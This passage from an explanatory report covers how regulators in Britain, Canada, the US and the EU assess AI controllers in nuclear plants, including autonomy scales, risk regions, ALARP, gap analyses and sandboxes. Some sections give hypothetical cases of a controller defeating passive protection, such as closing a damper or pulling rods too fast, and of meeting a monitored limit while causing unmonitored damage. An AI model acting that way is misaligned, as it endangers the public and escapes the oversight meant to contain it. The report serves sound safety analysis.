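NCC Group also points out that when designers give such systems goals to reach and states to avoid, they can omit things a human would take for granted. For example, an AI instructed to match electricity demand and keep temperatures below a limit might change power sharply many times a day. The repeated heating and cooling could slowly crack the metal even if temperatures stayed below the limit, so a monitor that checks only that limit would never intervene.

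### The premise that decides it

NCC Group's and Bye's positions are closer than they look. NCC Group makes an exception for plants where outside constraints limit what the AI can do, such as a robot in an enclosed space, and Bye's argument depends on the same kind of limit. If the worst outcome stays acceptable for every command the controller can physically carry out, the impossibility of listing the AI's plans doesn't matter for public safety. NCC Group's objection stands if the worst outcome stays acceptable only while the controller behaves roughly as its designers expected.

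Passive safety isn't enough by itself, because each passive feature works only under certain conditions. The following invented examples show how a controller might violate those conditions.

| Passive protection | What it assumes | How a controller could break the assumption | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons | Reactivity rises slowly enough, and by a small enough amount | It pulls the rods out too fast or too far | Motors with a low top speed, and mechanical stops |
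| Air carries heat away from the vessel | The air ducts are open | It closes a damper to save heat | No connection between the controller and the damper |
| The metal can absorb the first hours of decay heat | The reactor was within its normal power and temperature before shutdown | It runs the reactor above its normal power | A separate trip on power and temperature |

None of the remedies in the last column depends on the AI's judgement, so the owner doesn't have to prove that the AI always makes good decisions. The owner does need evidence that the controller cannot defeat the passive protection, which engineers can get from wiring diagrams, motor limits and tests of the trip.

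Part 57 might allow an even simpler argument. According to POWER Magazine, the NRC could base its analysis on a "maximum hypothetical accident", the worst case, instead of working through many possible events. If the owner assumes that a large share of the radioactive material escapes, whatever the cause, and people nearby would still receive an acceptable dose, then the public's safety doesn't depend on the controller, provided that no larger release is possible. The controller still matters if the owner assumed a small release because the fuel is supposed to stay intact.

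Even then, the owner would have other reasons to want a reliable controller. If the reactor shut down safely in winter but a repair crew needed three days to arrive, a remote town that depends on it for heat could be in danger.

### One operator for many reactors

An operator who oversees a fleet of reactors may have to handle problems at several of them simultaneously. If one person oversees 20 reactors and each needs attention once a year, unrelated problems would come up every two or three weeks on average. But the reactors may all run the same trained network, so a faulty software update or an unusual disturbance on the electricity grid could affect all 20 at once. If the operator needs ten minutes for each, the last reactor waits more than three hours.

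Passive safety would have to protect every reactor for that long, and the operator would need to know which one to look at first. The owner could reduce the risk by updating one reactor at a time and running the new version for some weeks before installing it on the others. The owner could also keep a conventional controller on each reactor, so that the whole fleet could switch to conventional control without waiting for a person.

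Bye expects that people will always have a role in the round-the-clock safety of nuclear plants, because some of the designers' assumptions will turn out to be false. Assumptions about passive safety can be false too, since an air duct can fill with snow and a vessel may shed less heat after ten years than it did when new. Someone still has to inspect the reactor and compare its behaviour with the original calculations, though this person doesn't need to sit at the controls.

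Remote siting may also become a weaker part of the argument. Part 53 already offers an alternative to the traditional preference for sites with few people nearby, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The proposed Part 57 would allow microreactors within population centres. An owner who wanted to run one there without an operator could not rely on distance to protect the public, so would need stronger evidence that the passive protection works whatever the controller does.

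## How regulators tie the requirements to the AI's place

Regulators require different proof for an AI that controls an unattended microreactor than for one that searches documents. Oak Ridge National Laboratory points out that which US regulations apply depends on what a plant uses AI for. For example, an AI that helps set a plant's operating limits must meet requirements that don't apply to one that schedules maintenance. British, Canadian and American regulators have begun to sort these uses by how much the AI does without a person and how much harm its failure could cause.

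### Two scales of autonomy

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in May 2023, defines five levels. The examples in the table apply these definitions to uses described earlier.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Conventional equipment and procedures | A PID controller holds a water level |
| 1: Insight | AI assists people in ways that would not affect safety or control | An engineer searches old event reports with an AI assistant |
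| 2: Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person checks them and carries them out | A diagnosis tool advises the crew to isolate a steam generator |
| 3: Operation | AI decides and acts while a person supervises | The learned model at PUR-1 moves the auxiliary rod |
| 4: Full autonomy | AI operates the plant and adapts without relying on people | A microreactor starts up and changes power with nobody watching |

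The commission expects higher levels to need more scrutiny. It also distinguishes autonomy from automation, which follows rules written in advance. A conventional protection system is therefore automatic but not autonomous, even though it trips the reactor without operator action. In an autonomous system, training determines both when the system acts and what it does. If a trained network replaced the conventional trip, the function would move from level 0 to level 3 or 4, although the operators' role would stay the same.

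The British scale comes from the NCC Group study cited in earlier sections. Adelard, a safety consultancy within NCC Group, wrote the study under contract to ONR, so it contains Adelard's proposals, not ONR policy.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example | Nearest NRC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supply facts for a person to interpret | A language model summarises the last shift's plant data | 1 or 2 |
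| Advice | Suggest an action, which a person has to accept | A maintenance model recommends replacing a pump bearing | 1 or 2 |
| Limited control | Take simple actions within fixed limits, with some oversight | A network adjusts a tank's setpoint between 1.95 and 2.05 metres | 3 |
| Full autonomy | Plan complex sequences of actions across several systems, probably with little oversight | A controller takes a reactor from cold shutdown to full power | 3 or 4 |

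The two scales treat some systems differently. An alarm filter fits badly on the American scale. It isn't level 1, because hiding an alarm could affect safety, but it isn't quite level 2 either, because it makes no recommendations. On the British scale, it counts as providing information.

The NRC's scale and NCC Group's categories also differ on a controller that plans a whole start-up while a crew watches. The NRC's scale puts it at level 3 because people supervise it. NCC Group's definition of limited control would exclude it because it can do far more than move one valve. NCC Group's distinction is more useful for judging the evidence, because having a crew watch doesn't help engineers list every plan the controller might make. NCC Group recommends working out how to assure systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

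### Adding the consequences of failure

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. The model at PUR-1 acted by itself, but only on one weak rod in a very small reactor. A tool that only advises on the repair of emergency pumps could do more harm. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), therefore sorts AI uses into four regions by their autonomy and the harm a failure could do. The examples in the top row of this table are invented.

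| | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: searching training records | Region 2: adjusting the effluent clean-up |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: optimising control and protection |

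In region 3 there is time to check, but an unnoticed error could seriously affect safety, so the regulators want a robust way of verifying the output. In region 4 there may be no time for a useful check, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the effects when it doesn't.

A system can also be in the wrong region without anyone realising. The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses turbine maintenance data and finds tasks that the plant could drop. The AI has no connection to the reactor, but if dropping those tasks makes the turbine trip more often, the reactor will trip more often too. If turbine trips rise from one every two years to two a year, the protection system faces four times as many demands from this cause, and the frequency of resulting accidents also rises fourfold.

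In general, the regulators recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, and suggest pairing AI with simple equipment that prevents its unknown failures from causing harm. They also want several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends entirely on the AI. Where no AI standard exists, as for an assistant in the control room, an owner could start from the standards for control rooms and safety software, identify what they don't cover, and find other ways to manage the remaining risk.

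The three regulators state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one country's approval of a system doesn't commit the others.

### Three ways to justify the risk

NCC Group thinks that an owner is very unlikely to build enough confidence in the AI itself, so the justification has to cover the whole system around it. It describes three claims that an owner could make:

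1. The plant can tolerate the AI's failures, because no output it can produce causes a hazard.
2. The AI's failures could cause a hazard, but other equipment or a person prevents it.
3. The AI's failures could cause a hazard, but the AI prevents or reduces a more significant one.

An owner may need different claims for different hazards of the same system. The first claim applies to a learned controller that can only choose a setpoint within safe bounds, and the second applies to one that has a monitor and a proven backup controller.

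Under the third claim, some risk from the AI will remain. The three regulators give the example of an AI that takes over work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure where people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The AI might damage the enclosure, but the workers no longer receive radiation from the job. Suppose ten workers each receive 2 millisieverts a year, or 20 in total. If the AI breaks the enclosure once in 100 years and the leak gives people a total of 500 millisieverts, the average dose from leaks is 5 millisieverts a year, and the change is clearly worthwhile. If it breaks the enclosure once in 20 years, the average is 25 millisieverts a year, and the workers were better off before.

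The claim therefore depends on a failure rate, the figure that owners of learned systems find hardest to establish. A rough estimate would be enough in this example, because the AI is an improvement as long as it causes fewer than one leak in 25 years. A reactor owner weighing a small chance of a severe accident against a modest daily benefit would need a much more certain figure.

All three claims must also meet the British legal requirement to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An arrangement that improves on the old one may still fail this test if an even better one was available at a reasonable price.

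In X-ray inspection of welds, for example, a human inspector might miss 100 of 1,000 serious flaws and a trained network might miss 40. Replacing the inspector with the network would reduce the risk, but using both would leave only four flaws undetected if their mistakes are unrelated. The owner could therefore dismiss the inspector only by showing that the inspector's cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit of finding the other 36 flaws. The law sets no fixed ratio, so deciding whether the cost is grossly disproportionate takes judgement.

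ALARP also makes it hard to replace equipment that already works. NCC Group thinks an AI that is slightly better in some conditions is unlikely to pass if it introduces significant new kinds of failure. NCC Group sees more promise in optimisation, such as reducing temperature swings when a plant changes power, because engineers can often confine the AI to outputs that are safe even when they are not optimal.

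New technology may still increase uncertainty for a while. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) accepts this provided the owner keeps the risk tolerable and ALARP throughout. It suggests that extra protection may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until the owner understands the system better.

### Gaps in the American guidance

British regulation mostly sets goals and leaves the owner to show how a plant meets them. The NRC has more detailed rules and publishes regulatory guides describing acceptable ways to follow them. Most of the guides were written with conventional equipment and human staff in mind, so the commission asked the Southwest Research Institute to find out where they might not suit AI.

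The institute examined the regulations and more than 500 guides, and the NRC published the institute's report in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute considered whether AI could be used in the work each guide covers, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that use, and whether its guidance on evaluating AI was adequate. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories.

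The largest category of guides covers periodic testing and monitoring. These guides assume that people carry out the checks, whereas an AI could monitor the same equipment continuously. Other guides assume that an operator or technician will take a particular action, which creates a conflict if software takes it instead, even if the software does it well.

Habitability guides cover clean air, oxygen and low radiation in the control room. If a plant ran without a crew, the guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment, for example from overheating. The institute also found it unclear whether operators should train only on the controls that people still use, and whether AI systems should have switches for handing control back.

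The regulations themselves caused fewer problems. Most require an action to be completed without specifying that a human must do it. But the rules for modelling emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal require models based on physics, so a purely data-driven network could not satisfy them even if its predictions were better.

An NRC working group then considered nine options for how to respond, listed in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). The group preferred new guidance, which could range from a desk guide for NRC staff to a universal regulatory guide on AI. It was less keen on revising the old guides one by one, relying on professional bodies' AI standards, making new rules or changing nothing. It recommended choosing the form of guidance that suits each subject area, starting with near-term uses such as online monitoring.

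The commission also tried out a review. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025), in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, describe a mock application for the fault-finding tool PRO-AID. Argonne National Laboratory prepared the application, in which the tool monitors a system that purifies liquid sodium, and Sandia National Laboratories developed the method for evaluating it. The reviewers' requests for more information show what an applicant might have to explain:

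- how the developers divided their data between training and testing
- how accuracy varies with each input, and what happens if a faulty sensor is removed
- how they chose the threshold for reporting a fault
- how the plant would decide when to recalibrate the model
- how the tool would fit into existing maintenance procedures

Several of these requests concern the plant as much as the software. A tool that detects faults very accurately could still be unsafe if nobody knew what to do with its warnings. Vilim and colleagues conclude that the required accuracy should be based on the AI's effect on the safety of the whole system, but they leave the method for determining that accuracy to future research.

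The NRC presented a draft of the full report in March 2026, according to the agenda in its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Work on autonomous operation is further behind. The NRC's original *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* scheduled a study of how strict the requirements should be at each level of autonomy to finish around the end of 2026. Any guidance or rules would come afterwards, possibly later than 2027. They may also use a different term, because a September 2026 executive order has the commission replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its communications, according to the NRC's page on artificial intelligence.

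### Sandboxes without a live plant

Regulators have also used sandboxes, in which they work through a realistic proposal with operators and developers before anyone applies for approval. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs an international one called RegLab. Its first cycle took place from August to October 2025, according to *International RegLab Project* (Smeatham and Sefta, 2025). RegLab published its report in 2026.

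The exercise considered an AI that monitors a plant's live data and reports anomalies. According to Nuclear News, the participants agreed on the problem it would solve, described how a plant would use it, and built a mock safety case. They tested the argument for using such a system, not the system itself, so the exercise produced no detection or false-alarm rates.

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, an AI must be able to explain its output, but this is not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety, so plants will still need several independent layers of protection. The project's participants also wanted evidence that the data are of good quality and represent the conditions the AI will meet.

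These conclusions carry some weight because regulators from Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and the United States supported the project. The participants recommended working groups on the hardest unresolved problems, which are how to verify AI, where to draw practical boundaries around its use, and how to manage the remaining risk. Later RegLab cycles are due to cover cyber-security and the use of AI in preparing safety cases.

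ONR's British sandbox considered two proposals from industry, one to interpret X-ray images of welds and the other to sort radioactive waste and estimate its properties. Both used networks that stop learning before they enter service. ONR found no fundamental reason why either should be incompatible with the existing rules, but it says this is not a formal regulatory position and that approval would depend on the detailed design.

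### The EU's AI Act

The European Union instead regulates AI across the whole economy through the AI Act of 2024. The Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including AI intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. A nuclear plant in the EU would still need its national regulator's approval.

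It is less obvious how much of a nuclear plant this covers. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble adds that in critical infrastructure, these components directly protect people or the infrastructure but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned trip channel fits that description well. A learned level controller fits less clearly, because the plant can't run without level control and a separate trip is supposed to limit the danger if the controller fails.

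The preamble also excludes components used solely for cyber-security. That makes sense for a program that only reports suspicious traffic, but not for one that can cut a data link a safety system relies on. Nuclear regulators ask what a failure could do to the plant, which is a better test here than the component's stated purpose.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply.

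### Whether the requirements depend on the technology

The AI Act departs from Bye's principle that requirements should not change with the technology, because the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. If a conventional trip and a trained network did the same job, only the network would come under the Act.

Nuclear regulation is closer to Bye's position, at least for the safety target, because a level controller keeps its class and permitted failure rate whatever technology it uses. This makes sense because a flooded or dry reactor vessel is equally dangerous whatever caused it. Allowing AI to fail more often would make the plant less safe, while requiring it to fail less often would exclude some systems that are safer than the equipment they would replace.

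ONR organised its sandbox discussion around three claims that would apply to almost any equipment. The table shows what evidence an owner might use to support each one for the tank's level controller.

| Claim | Evidence for a PID controller | Evidence for a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are well enough defined | A written specification of how the controller should respond | Limits on the valve's movement, and proof that the training data cover the conditions in the plant |
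| The controller meets them when installed | Calculations, a list of possible part failures, and tests | Tests on separate data for each range of conditions, including sequences of readings, and proof that other equipment limits the effects of unlisted failures |
| It will go on meeting them | Maintenance, and checks limited to whatever has changed | Monitoring for changes in the plant's data, and a full set of new tests after any retraining |

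The claims in the first column are the same for both controllers, but an owner who offered only the PID evidence for a network would leave most of the risk unexamined. For example, a list of part failures would miss the bad commands a network can give while all its hardware is working.

Evidence about a network can also expire when nothing in the network has changed. NCC Group explains that a network usually performs best in the conditions that were most common in its training data, so the owner has to specify how often each condition occurs as well as the permitted range. Suppose a learned controller mishandles one power change in 1,000 near full power and one in 100 at low power. If 95 per cent of changes happen near full power, then

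overall failure rate = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145

This rate is about one in 690, which would meet a target of one in 500. If the plant later starts to follow grid demand, 40 per cent of its power changes might happen at low power. The rate would then rise to 0.0046, or about one in 220, and the controller would miss its target even though every reading is still within the permitted range. A PID controller may also do worse at low power, but an engineer can calculate how much worse before the plant changes its schedule.

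Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who reported on the working group, made a similar distinction in February 2025. He considered the regulations flexible enough for AI but said "it gets a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI is explainable (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

Bye's principle is therefore right if "requirements" means the safety target, but not if it means that every technology should pass the same checks. A fixed target can also amount to a ban in practice. If an owner has to show no more than one failure in 10,000 demands and no available method can show this for a network, the network can't be used there, however good it may be. The three regulators accept this outcome where the consequences of failure are very high. The owner can still move the AI to a place with a weaker target, or add conventional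 equipment and base the safety claim on that.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Officially, both regulators are fairly confident that their current approaches suit AI. The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clarification. ONR says its sandbox confirmed that goal-setting regulation suits AI, because the regulator doesn't have to wait for detailed rules. Both were judging their own systems, and ONR drew its conclusion from two image-recognition projects, neither of which would control a reactor. Their view is still reasonable as far as the law is concerned, because neither needs a new law to reject an owner who cannot show that a plant is safe.

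The case for more guidance concerns what evidence would show that a system meets the requirements. Dennis reports that without guidance, both the applicant and the reviewer struggle to tell whether an application is complete. In the Oconee review, for example, a company spent years arguing over evidence for ordinary software. An owner with a learned controller would have less guidance to work from. In 2023 the British regulators found little established good practice for regulating AI, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. In 2026 ONR noted that there was still no recognised consensus on how to assure AI.

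The two views are compatible because one concerns the rules and the other the evidence. However, a universal AI guide would probably help less than several specific ones, because the evidence needed for a document search has little in common with that needed for a trip channel. A guide covering both would have to be very long or very vague.

Critics outside the industry worry that AI is arriving faster than anyone can settle these matters. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the demand for electricity to run AI was weakening nuclear regulation, and objected to using language models to speed up licensing. The regulators acknowledged part of the problem in their 2024 principles, where, according to MeriTalk, they described AI's pace as "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow pace of change.

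There is little sign that the adoption of AI in control and shutdown loops has outpaced the rules. ONR knows of only a few operational uses of AI in nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions, and an American owner would need the NRC's approval to replace a trip system with a neural network. The concern is much stronger for off-line tools, because power companies had accepted AI for most American reactors by October 2026, while the NRC was still deciding what kind of guidance to write.

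American plants can also make many changes without asking the NRC first if their own evaluation shows that the change meets certain criteria. At the NRC's September 2025 workshop, the AI company Nuclearn gave a talk on how AI is transforming these evaluations. A plant could therefore use one AI tool to help decide whether another needs the NRC's approval. A short guide listing the uses of AI that always need approval would address this sooner than new rules could.
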